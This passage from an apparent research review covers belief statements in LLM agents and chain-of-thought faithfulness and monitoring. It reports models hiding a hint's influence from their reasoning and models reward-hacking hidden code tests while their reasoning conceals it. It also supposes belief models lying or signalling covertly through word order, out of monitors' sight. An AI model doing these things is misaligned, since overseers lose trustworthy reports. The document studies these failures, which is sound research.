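An agent that combined the untrained model's lines with the trained model's responses to them would answer early on 22% of these turns, compared with 69% for the reverse combination. Sin and colleagues average the two ways of making the swap and attribute 53–83% of the drop in early answers in the tabletop games, depending on the model, to changes in how the agents respond to their lines.

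Training on the action term also changed the lines, because it trains the whole turn. "Cups 2, 4" can become more likely because the agent tends to lift a cup after writing that line, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the line is true.

In the tabletop games, training on the action term alone made Qwen3-VL-4B's lines much more accurate in comparable positions. Sin and colleagues compared positions that both the untrained and trained agents had reached, matching them by game and by the number of answers still possible. Where several answers remained, the share of exact lines rose from 45.8% to 85.3%. Training with the belief term as well brought it to only 86.0%. Over all HiddenGames turns, though, the share of exact lines fell from 46.8% to 41.0% after training on the action term alone. The trained agent reached later positions that the untrained one rarely did, and it often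 continued to list several answers after the evidence had ruled out all but one.

A line rewarded only through the next action could become an announcement of that action. The agent might decide in its reasoning to keep looking, then write a line that fits that decision. The line and the action would agree without the line causing the action. Sin and colleagues' measures are correlations, so they cannot rule this out. A stronger test would be to change the line after the reasoning and check whether the action changes too, much as Okcu and colleagues did with reasoning text. The previous line also reappears in the next turn's prompt, so it could affect the action that way as well, and the experiment does not separate the two routes.

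Another useful test would have a program reject any answer the untrained model gives while its line names several possibilities, to show how much the model gains just from following its own lines. Sin and colleagues tried a more general intervention, in which a program asked the agent to check its evidence before accepting the agent's first answer. The untrained models' accuracy rose by 6.1 to 11.3 points on RoboQuest but changed by at most 1.9 points on the other benchmarks.

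### When the agent acts on a mistaken belief

The trained agents did better because they gathered more evidence before answering. On HiddenGames, they had sufficient evidence in 51% of games when they answered, compared with 8% for untrained models that wrote no belief line. The share rose from 0.4% to 12% on Pro-Worlds and from 36% to 74% on RoboQuest. The trained agents took more steps, each about as informative as before. In the tabletop games, even random steps eventually reveal enough to determine the answer.

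With the same amount of evidence, the agents were no more accurate than before, and on HiddenGames they were less accurate. Answering with more evidence raised accuracy on HiddenGames by about 27 points, but making more mistakes at the same level of evidence lowered it by about 9. In one cup game, Qwen3-VL-8B was looking for an orange cylinder. It lifted cups 1, 2 and 3 and wrote an exact line after each lift. It then found the orange cylinder under cup 4 but mistook it for a yellow one, wrote that only cup 5 was possible, and answered "cup 5".

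The action followed from a line that was wrong. Mistakes like this were common. In the tabletop games, only 56% and 52% of the answers the two Qwen3-VL models gave with sufficient evidence were correct, compared with 87% for Qwen3.5-4B.

These errors also expose a limit of the exact posterior, which assumes that the agent sees each object correctly. An agent that cannot tell orange from yellow should remain uncertain after lifting cup 4, even though the simulator's posterior leaves no uncertainty. The agent can list cups 4 and 5 in its belief line but cannot state there that cup 4 is 80% likely. Agents with noisy observations would need to state such probabilities, which would make it harder to judge whether the line and the action agree. More capable models might make fewer visual mistakes, but they might also contradict themselves less to begin with, as Smolin and Wilder found, leaving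 less for this training to fix.

The action term can also make agents wait too long. In Minesweeper, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B ended 81 of 100 games without answering, and in 44 of these it had learned nothing in its last ten turns. Sin and colleagues suggest that this kind of delay arises because the reward penalizes an early answer heavily but an extra step only slightly. (Their appendix also has a rule that the teacher always answers once the evidence identifies the answer, which seems to make an extra step at that point far more costly.)

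### Beliefs graded by a language model

Sin and colleagues also used a language model to judge agents' beliefs during training. The reward has the same form as in *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The agent writes a list of claims, each with a word such as "confirmed" or "probable". The judge gives one score for whether the list takes account of the newest observation and another for whether its claims match the true hidden state. The belief reward averages these two scores with a score for using varied certainty words and a score for the final outcome, then multiplies the result by a score for correct format.

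This reward trains only the words that state the belief. The outcome alone trains the reasoning and the action, through PPO, a standard method in which a second network estimates how well the agent is likely to do.

The judged agents were 13.0 points more accurate on average than PPO agents that wrote no beliefs. But PPO training without beliefs had lowered the models' accuracy by 5.1 points. Compared with untrained models that wrote a belief line, the judged agents gained only 4.1 points on average. They gained 10.7 points on RoboQuest and 2.1 on HiddenGames, and lost 0.5 on Pro-Worlds.

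It is unclear how much of this gain came from the judge, because Sin and colleagues did not include an agent that writes the same kind of claims but trains only on outcomes. Their action-trained agents beat the judged agents by 9.3 points on average, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging beliefs either. The action-trained agents received a score for every action based on the evidence, while the judged agents' actions earned credit only from the final outcome, which rewards lucky guesses.

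The judged agents continued to guess early. On HiddenGames, they gave 59–94% of their answers before the evidence was sufficient, depending on the model, compared with 35–43% for the action-trained agents. Sin and colleagues could not measure how often the judged agents' actions contradicted their beliefs, because a program cannot reliably convert their free-form claims into a set of possible answers.

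This baseline also does not test the full design of Singh and colleagues' Agent-BRACE. Sin and colleagues gave every agent its complete history, so an agent could choose its action from past observations and ignore the belief it had written. In Agent-BRACE, one model writes the belief, and a second model chooses the action from the goal, that belief and the current observation, without seeing the earlier history.

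## Letting the agent see only its stated belief

In a belief bottleneck, developers hide the history from an agent when it chooses an action, so past evidence affects the action mainly or only through the agent's written belief. This can stop the agent from bypassing that belief, but it does not determine what the belief's words mean to the model that acts on them.

### What goes in and out at each step

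Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, use a strict version that calls one language model twice per turn:

1. To update the belief, the model receives the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the resulting observation. It reasons, then writes a new belief.
2. To choose an action, it receives only the instructions and the new belief.

In the cup game, after the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, the model that chooses the next action receives only the rules and the line "cups 2, 4". Its input doesn't include which cup the agent lifted first or what it found there. The agent's history can therefore affect its next action only through that line, so two games that produce the same line must give the same probabilities for the next action.

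The action can still be bad. For example, a policy might answer whenever the line names two cups, which would reproduce the habit of answering after two lifts.

Lidayan and colleagues found that when DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, could see both its belief and its history, it tended to ignore the belief and work everything out again. In one game of Wordle, its belief already gave the pattern S_ART, but it went back through its earlier guesses to recover the same pattern. With the history hidden, it reasoned directly from the belief.

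The drawback is that mistakes in the belief carry forward. Compared with using the full history, the bottleneck lowered success rates by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the game. In one game, R1 had to find the four-digit code 4518. It guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were correct and in the right place, which, together with its previous belief, left 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1's new belief included feedback it had never received and listed only 4527 and 4537 as possible. An agent that acts faithfully on that belief will not try 4518 until new feedback contradicts the belief.

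### Agent-BRACE

The two models in Agent-BRACE start as copies of the same small language model. Singh and colleagues give them these inputs:

new belief = belief model (goal, previous belief, new observation)

action = policy model (goal, new belief, new observation)

The belief's claims cover the agent's location, the exits, the objects, what the agent is carrying and its progress. Their certainty words form a scale of seven levels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The policy model earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. The belief model earns the reward described earlier, in which a language model judges tracking and correctness:

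belief reward = format × ¼ × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

- **Format** is a multiplier that removes the whole reward if the belief breaks the required structure.
- **Tracking** is the share of newly observed facts that the belief includes, multiplied by the share of its claims that are not out of date.
- **Correctness** gives full credit for a true claim with a suitable certainty word, half credit for a true claim with a badly chosen word, and none for a false claim.
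- **Diversity** measures how evenly the claims are spread over the seven certainty levels.
- **Success** is γᵗ if the agent wins and 0 if it loses, where t is the turn and γ is a discount factor below 1.

The success term pays the belief model for what the policy model achieved with its beliefs.

The diversity term can reward false doubt. Suppose an agent makes four true claims about things it has just seen. If it marks all four "confirmed", it scores 1 for correctness and 0 for diversity. If it changes one to "probable", correctness falls to 0.875 at worst, but diversity rises to about 0.29, so the total reward goes up. One of the paper's examples may reflect this incentive. After reading that a shelf had nothing on it, the belief model wrote both that the shelf was empty and that it was "unknown" whether the shelf held any items.

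Singh and colleagues trained the agents on text adventures and tested them on new adventures, treasure hunts and cooking games. Agent-BRACE won 72.8% of games on average with Qwen2.5-3B and 79.3% with Qwen3-4B. Agents trained on the same game outcomes but acting on the full history won 58.3% and 74.0%. In the cooking games, however, the Qwen3-4B agent with the full history won 75.5%, against 69.0% for Agent-BRACE.

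The researchers also removed or changed parts of the method:

| Average games won | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| No tracking or correctness reward | not reported | 75.3% |
| No initial imitation or game-specific prompt | not reported | 69.3% |
| Two certainty levels instead of seven | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Success as the only belief reward | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Belief model frozen | 51.3% | 56.7% |
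| Belief model frozen, writing plain summaries | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The version that won 69.3% still received every belief reward, although Singh and colleagues describe it as lacking "belief supervision". It lacked an earlier stage in which the belief model imitated beliefs written by GPT-5.4 mini, and its prompt contained no details specific to the games.

Training the belief model mattered more than grading its claims for truth. Freezing the belief model lowered performance by over 20 percentage points with either base model. With Qwen3-4B, removing the two judged scores lowered performance by 4.0 points. Also removing the format and diversity rewards, which left success as the only belief reward, brought the total drop to 18.5 points. With only the judged scores removed, the agent won fewer adventures (72% instead of 88%) but more cooking games (82% instead of 69%). The researchers don't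 report how much results for these versions varied between training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

They also report that the beliefs became better calibrated during a game. They converted each certainty word into a probability and calculated a Brier score, without the minus sign used earlier, so lower is better. The score fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 expected from chance, which an agent would score by giving every claim a probability of one half. The paper mistakenly describes 0.28 as well below 0.25.

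Part of the problem is that the conversion treats "unknown" as a probability of 0, as if the agent were sure the claim was false. The judge found that 68% of "unknown" claims were true in the early steps and 54% in later ones. The score may also have improved because the agent had seen more. The share of claims marked "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%, and at least 95% of those were true, so the average score would improve even if no certainty word became more reliable.

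### Grading beliefs behind a bottleneck

Lidayan and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a belief reward can improve actions. They trained agents to find the three different characters that open a lock. After each guess, the agent learns whether each character is in the right place, elsewhere in the lock or absent. A program works out which characters are still possible in each position, and the agent's stated belief earns a reward of 1 if it matches exactly and 0 otherwise. This reward trains only the belief text, while the game's outcome trains both beliefs and actions.

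| Wrong guesses per game, after training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, outcome reward | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Bottleneck, outcome reward | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Bottleneck, outcome and belief rewards | 9.0 | 8.3 |

The belief reward removed the disadvantage of hiding the history. But in Sin and colleagues' experiment, adding a belief reward did not make agents more accurate. One likely reason is that those agents could see all their past observations, so a better belief line gave them no new information. An agent that sees only its stated belief, by contrast, cannot use a past observation that the belief omits. The experiments also differ in their tasks and action rewards, so a direct test would apply the same belief reward with the history visible and with it hidden. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents that wrote beliefs with the history visible, but did not grade those beliefs.

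The second grading method doesn't need a program to supply the correct belief. It measures how well the model can reconstruct its latest observation from the new belief, given its previous belief and last action. In a task where the agent questions a simulated user and then writes code, this method raised the share of tests passed from 45.5% to 47.9%, compared with 51.9% for an agent with the full history. But the same model writes the belief and reconstructs the observation, so a private code would score as well as plain English if the model could decode it. The beliefs printed in the paper are still readable.

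### How information gets around the belief

Agent-BRACE's policy model sees the current observation as well as the stated belief. In its text games, the observation usually states where the agent is and what it is carrying, so the belief could be wrong about both without changing the action. The grader would penalize these mistakes, but correcting them might not help the policy, which can read the same facts in the observation.

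Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, also let the agent see the newest observation. Their agent keeps the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions it has tried at that stage, the actions available and a selection of past observations. They call this a belief state but note that it does not estimate the probabilities of different states of the world. They train the agent to imitate successful runs labelled with the stage of the task and the observations worth keeping, rather than rewarding its beliefs. The agent completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments. This is good evidence that an agent can manage with a compact record, but it is little evidence about whether the agent acts on an estimate of what is true.

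A belief can also contain the decision. If the belief includes "lift cup 2 next", the policy only has to copy the instruction, because the model already made the choice while writing the belief, when it could see more of the evidence. Agent-BRACE's prompt forbids plans for this reason. In Lidayan and colleagues' tests of untrained agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro ended one belief by stating what it should investigate next.

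Finally, the wording can carry information that doesn't affect the score. A grader that converts the line into a set of cups gives "cups 2, 4" and "cups 4, 2" the same score. The belief model could therefore signal which cup to choose by listing it first, and the policy could learn to follow the order. A person reading the line would see an accurate belief and miss the signal.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

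Researchers have studied this problem for years in concept bottleneck models, most of which classify images. These models first predict concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then use only those predictions to choose a label, like the bird's species. Leakage occurs when the predicted concepts carry information beyond their intended meaning.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They used equal numbers of odd and even digits but no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. With only the correct answers to go on, it would have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69% because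 the probabilities also reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. A network that sees only another network's stated beliefs can therefore learn to use unintended information in them, even if training gave the first network no incentive to include it.

Accurate concepts do not rule out leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two models of the same design on images of three-dimensional shapes, changing only the weight on the concept loss. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones:

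| Weight on the concept loss | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The second model's labels depended on details of the predicted values that the accuracy score ignores. For example, the score counts both 0.6 and 0.9 as "yes", but the part of the model that chooses the label can treat them differently. In the researchers' other experiments, a higher weight on the concept loss generally reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

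A researcher could test an agent with the same substitution, replacing its stated belief with an equally accurate one in different words, or with the belief that the evidence supports, and checking whether the agent still acts well. Singh and colleagues do not report such a test, and Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine in detail how grading beliefs affected which actions the agent chose.

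Some leakage may be useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that a list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires. A model without leakage that had only 22 concepts for identifying bird species was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra, unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good as the first model's.

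The lock game has a similar gap. Suppose the agent tries 0, 1 and 2 on a lock that uses ten digits, and learns that 0 belongs in the second or third position and that 1 and 2 are absent. The program's lists of possible digits for each position don't record that 0 must appear somewhere, so they allow 294 codes when only 84 fit the evidence. If the agent adds "0 is in the lock" to its stated belief, its policy gets valuable information that doesn't affect the grade. This addition is harmless because a person can read it too.

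### Keeping the meaning of the words

Rewarding a belief for the success of later actions encourages the belief model to write what helps the policy, whether or not it is true. Suppose a policy in the cup game answers too early. It guesses whenever the line lists two cups, and lifts the first cup listed whenever the line lists three. After the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, the accurate line "cups 2, 4" leads to a guess worth 0.5 on average. The false line "cups 2, 3, 4" makes the policy lift cup 2, which is worth 0.9. The text still controls the action, but it lists cup 3 only as a signal to keep looking.

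Agent-BRACE's correctness term only partly discourages false claims. If a belief makes ten checkable claims, one false claim lowers the correctness score by a tenth. Correctness and success have equal weight. If the other terms are unaffected, a false claim early in a game therefore increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of winning by more than about 10 percentage points. Rewarding accuracy alone would remove the incentive to lie but would not teach the belief model which facts the policy needs.

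Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured a similar conflict in translation. One model translated French image captions into English, and another translated the English into German. The researchers scored both languages by their overlap with human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 27.18 | 16.30 |
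| English-to-German model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, rewarded for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both models, also rewarded for fluent English that matches the image | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Rewarding only the German output badly damaged the intermediate English and improved the German by about two points over training the second model alone. Adding rewards for fluency and meaning restored most of the English quality and produced the best German. Protecting a message's meaning therefore doesn't have to make the message less useful.

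A newer result seems to conflict with this, but it does not show how much the meaning of a model's words has to change in practice. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that rewarding only correct answers sets no limit on how far a model's text can drift from human language, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward the model can reach. The paper's measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, and it counts growing certainty about the answer as drift, so a model could drift without limit by this measure while still reasoning in plain English.

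To remedy harmful leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga trained the model to choose the right label when the true concepts replaced its own predictions. This made leaky models respond properly to corrections. An agent's developers could similarly replace its belief some of the time with one computed by a program. In the cup game, the policy would then have to act well on "cups 2, 4" when the line has only its literal meaning, and would lose reward for guessing. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses hand-built beliefs throughout, but does not train the policy further. Replacing the agent's belief in training works only where a program can compute the supported belief.

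## Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

A belief line is short and follows a set format, so a program or a judge can grade it. Most current language models also write a chain of thought before they answer, working through the problem more freely in ordinary sentences. The question is still in the model's input when it answers, unless developers hide it, much as a belief bottleneck hides the history. The model can therefore answer directly from the question and make little use of its written reasoning.

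A model uses written reasoning partly to work out its answer. Suppose a shop receives 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 eggs break. A model that writes "3 × 12 = 36" can read the 36 back and subtract 5 from it. Each token comes from one pass through a fixed number of layers, so writing down intermediate results lets the model solve problems that need more steps than one pass allows. The text is also a statement to its readers, who will take "3 × 12 = 36" as an account of how the model reached 31.

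A model's written reasoning can be useful as working notes but explain its answer poorly, because it can leave out anything the model can handle without writing it down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites an argument that reasoning text is best seen as an "externalized computational state" rather than an attempt to communicate.

Reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. It is monitorable to the degree that a reader can use it to predict a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it copied its answer from a hint. This follows the definition in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. If a model's reasoning always became vague when it copied an answer, a monitor could detect the copying even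 if the model never mentioned it. A model might also describe its arithmetic accurately but leave out the hint the monitor was looking for.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how they compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, which changed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning.

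Many models now write separate thinking text before the answer they show the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the thinking text with the answer text in 12 models with public weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a claim to have seen the answer key. Young kept the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, then searched both texts for words related to the hint.

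| Thinking text | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Does not | 55.4% |
| Does not | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Does not | Does not | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have seen no sign of the hint in about two thirds of these cases, compared with 11.8% for someone who also read the thinking text.

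In one case, the question was what percentage of Americans consider uncensored media very important, and the hint gave B as the answer, based on unauthorized access to the answer key. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B repeated this claim in its thinking text and chose B, but its final answer was just the letter. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its final answer that it had relied on the hint. Across all hints, the share of cases in which only the thinking text mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%, depending on the model.

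Much of this gap comes from short answers. In the models with the largest gaps, the most common pattern was an answer of a single letter, which leaves out both the hint and the reasoning. In one of the more troubling cases, a question about catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text favoured the correct option, but its final answer supported the hinted one with a medical explanation absent from the thinking text.

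The word search also misses paraphrases and counts words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" even when they have nothing to do with the hint. A model can repeat a hint without saying that it relied on it. Some models would have given the hinted wrong answer without the hint, in which case there was no influence to report.

*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train more faithful reasoning, uses a stricter version of the test. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and these are open-ended so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by luck. A second language model then judges whether the reasoning explicitly acknowledges the hint's influence. Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), first searches for set phrases, then passes the remaining cases to three model judges, who vote. Young reports that the choice of method can change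 the measured rate of faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

Published rates vary even more widely. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tested two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Their judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. These studies used different models, hints and judges, so none of the figures is a general rate for language models.

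*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling a model's reasoning unfaithful for leaving out a hint, because this assumes that the model's internal computation can be written out cleanly as a series of steps. Suppose a model compares two options, finds them about equally good, and leans towards the hinted one. Its written comparison may accurately describe most of what happened. The test has found an omission, which could still be serious if the hint decided the answer.

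### Editing the reasoning

A hint test changes the question, but researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced several such tests, including cutting the reasoning short and inserting a mistake. In the egg problem, a researcher could change 36 to 46 and let the model continue. If the model answers 41, the answer depends on the written number. If it still answers 31, it either didn't use the number or detected the mistake.

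Jia and Mu (2026) ran this test on Google's Gemma-2-9B in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took the model's correct solutions, made one step in each false, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The last column of the table shows how often the continuation followed the false step to a wrong answer.

| Problems | Accuracy before any edit | Error carried through to the answer |
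|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the arithmetic problems had edited numbers while the others had edited statements. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations and found that difficulty mattered much more than the kind of edit. Edited statements misled the model in only 6.5% of school arithmetic cases, while edited numbers misled it in 64.5% of harder arithmetic cases.

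Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. The results also fit a model that reads its reasoning carefully and corrects the error without comment, which is easier on easy problems. They tried to separate these explanations by asking a language model to classify the continuations that avoided the error. The share it classed as silently ignoring the edit ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions, so only the rate of carried-through errors is reliable. That rate measures whether the text constrains the answer, which Jia and Mu distinguish from whether the text reflects the model's internal computation. A model could always follow its written steps and still leave out why it chose them.

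### Finding when the answer is already fixed

A model can keep reasoning after it has in effect chosen its answer, as happened in the maze studied by Okcu and colleagues. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by predicting the final answer in three ways at many points in the reasoning. The first used a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations. The second made the model stop reasoning and answer immediately. In the third, another language model read the reasoning so far and judged whether the original model had settled on an answer.

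On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on, with 0 meaning they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so harder questions did not close the gap in every model.

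Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only cases in which reasoning clearly helped, meaning that the model failed when it had to answer immediately and became much more confident after reasoning. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Typically, a single sentence produced most of the rise in confidence, and the answer stayed the same after that. This sentence came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Even when a model needs to reason, it may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

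They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. In one condition, they cut the reasoning off at the decisive sentence and altered numbers up to that point. In the other, they kept the full text and altered only the numbers after that sentence.

| Numbers altered | Same answer, earlier numbers changed | Same answer, later numbers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
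| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Altering half of the numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in calling that text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. Their way of locating the decisive sentence also hides the value of checking. If a model rechecks its work, finds a mistake and changes its answer, the decisive sentence will come at or after the correction, so the only checks left in the later text are those that found nothing wrong. Those checks were still useful because they could have caught a mistake.

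Suppose a model settles on an answer early in its reasoning and states a belief about the question near the end. Rewarding that belief would improve text that comes too late to influence the answer, unless training also changed how the model reached the answer.

### When training rewards only the answer

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on the final answer and its format. This training can still change the reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured such changes in Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 over 800 training steps.

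The main tests used planted hints, and another language model, the monitor, judged from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. The monitor's score is the share of influenced cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced cases and clears 75% of the others scores 0.60, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

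Monitorability often rose without being rewarded, and how much it rose depended on the training data. The table shows averages across the two models and a subset of the tests. "Early" is the best improvement during the first 300 steps, and "later" is the change after that peak.

| Training data | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
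| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column records the best of several measurements, so chance will have made the gains look somewhat larger. Instruction-following tasks, which reward a model for obeying explicit constraints, also showed an advantage in a separate test, where Xiong and colleagues trained models first on the other three kinds of data and then on instruction following. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 when trained without instruction-following data. The smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420.

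Monitorability also depended on other training conditions. The smaller model's average score was 0.21 after training on mathematics problems it rarely solved and 0.39 after training on easier ones. The score was 0.29 when the model could write up to 8,192 tokens during training and 0.36 when the limit was 4,096, even though the longer limit slightly improved its accuracy. Monitorability and capability rose together in some tests and moved in opposite directions in others.

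These gains do not clearly show that answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In more monitorable versions of the models, answers gave more weight to the prompt and less to the reasoning. They warn that a model might score well because both its reasoning and its answer follow the prompt closely. But when they changed the reasoning's conclusion, the more monitorable versions of Qwen3-4B were more likely to change their answers to match. In the smaller model, that relationship held in mathematics but varied elsewhere.

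### Changing how the model learns from a reward

Developers could also try to train the reasoning directly. Penalizing its content can remove a model's admission of a behaviour without removing the behaviour, a well-known risk that Xiong and colleagues note from earlier studies. Three papers from May 2026 take other approaches.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They start from three conditions that faithful reasoning should meet, where P is the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer:

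- The reasoning is sufficient if it largely determines the answer, so that H(A | C), the uncertainty about A given C, is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing once the reasoning is known, so that I(P; A | C), the remaining information that P gives about A, is close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

If a hint changes a model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. The reasoning may still be sufficient, because an observer could work out the answer from its conclusion.

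In ordinary training, a rewarded answer strengthens whatever made it more likely, including any direct route from the hint to the answer. Jia and colleagues tried four ways to discourage this shortcut. The first hides the prompt from the answer tokens while calculating the update. The second leaves that calculation unchanged but blocks the learning signal between the answer tokens and the prompt. The third, called CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with this. After training, the model can still see the prompt when it answers, so these methods discourage the shortcut but don't make it impossible.

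In the first experiment, a small Gemma model was trained on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, so it could earn about 75% of the reward by copying the hint. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints, and its reasoning often didn't mention them. All four methods made the hinted number appear more often in the reasoning.

That measure is weak evidence of disclosure, because when the hint is right, a model that works out the sum without using it will write the same number. A better test changed the hint either in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary training, the answer came to depend more on the prompt than on the reasoning. With three of the four methods, it depended on the reasoning about as much as on the prompt, or more, which is direct evidence that the methods changed what the answer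 depended on.

In a second task, models had to repair faulty code and earned reward for passing a set of visible tests. They learned to write programs that listed the expected outputs, which passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models' reasoning almost never revealed this strategy. Three of the methods made the reasoning reveal it much more often, while blocking the learning signal along the direct route did not, and none of the methods stopped the models from using it.

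The strongest evidence that the gains carry over comes from ordinary mathematics training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems without hints, then planted wrong hints in 1,000 test problems. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary training were about equally accurate without hints, and followed wrong hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the reasoning mentioned the hints less and less in the cases where the model followed them, but with CoT Gradient the rate of indirect mentions rose to about 90%. Training never rewarded mentioning a hint, so the model had no direct incentive to produce admissions for a grader.

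### Withholding reward for reasoning after the answer is fixed

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) try to reduce the text that models write after their answer has settled. Their method, ProFIL, forces a model to answer partway through its reasoning to find the earliest point at which it would answer correctly. They label every later step "theater" and train a probe to recognize such steps from the activations of a frozen copy of the model. During reinforcement learning, the frozen copy processes each attempt. If the probe's average score is too high, the attempt gets no reward, even if its answer is correct.

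The experiments compared ProFIL with ordinary training on four kinds of task, using versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probe flagged whole attempts in three of the tasks and individual blocks of planning in the tool-use task.

| Task | Flagged, ordinary → ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary → ProFIL |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 0.6% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 83.0% |
| Competitive programming | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% |
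| Tool use | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% |
| General knowledge | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal describe these as reductions of 11–100%, but the 100% is a fall from 3 attempts in 500 to none, and in general knowledge the number fell from 8 to 4. Only the programming result is clearly larger than the measurement uncertainty, and each result comes from a single training run. The programming accuracies in the table come from the final models, while the paper's headline comparison uses each model's best score during training, which rose from 30% to 37%.

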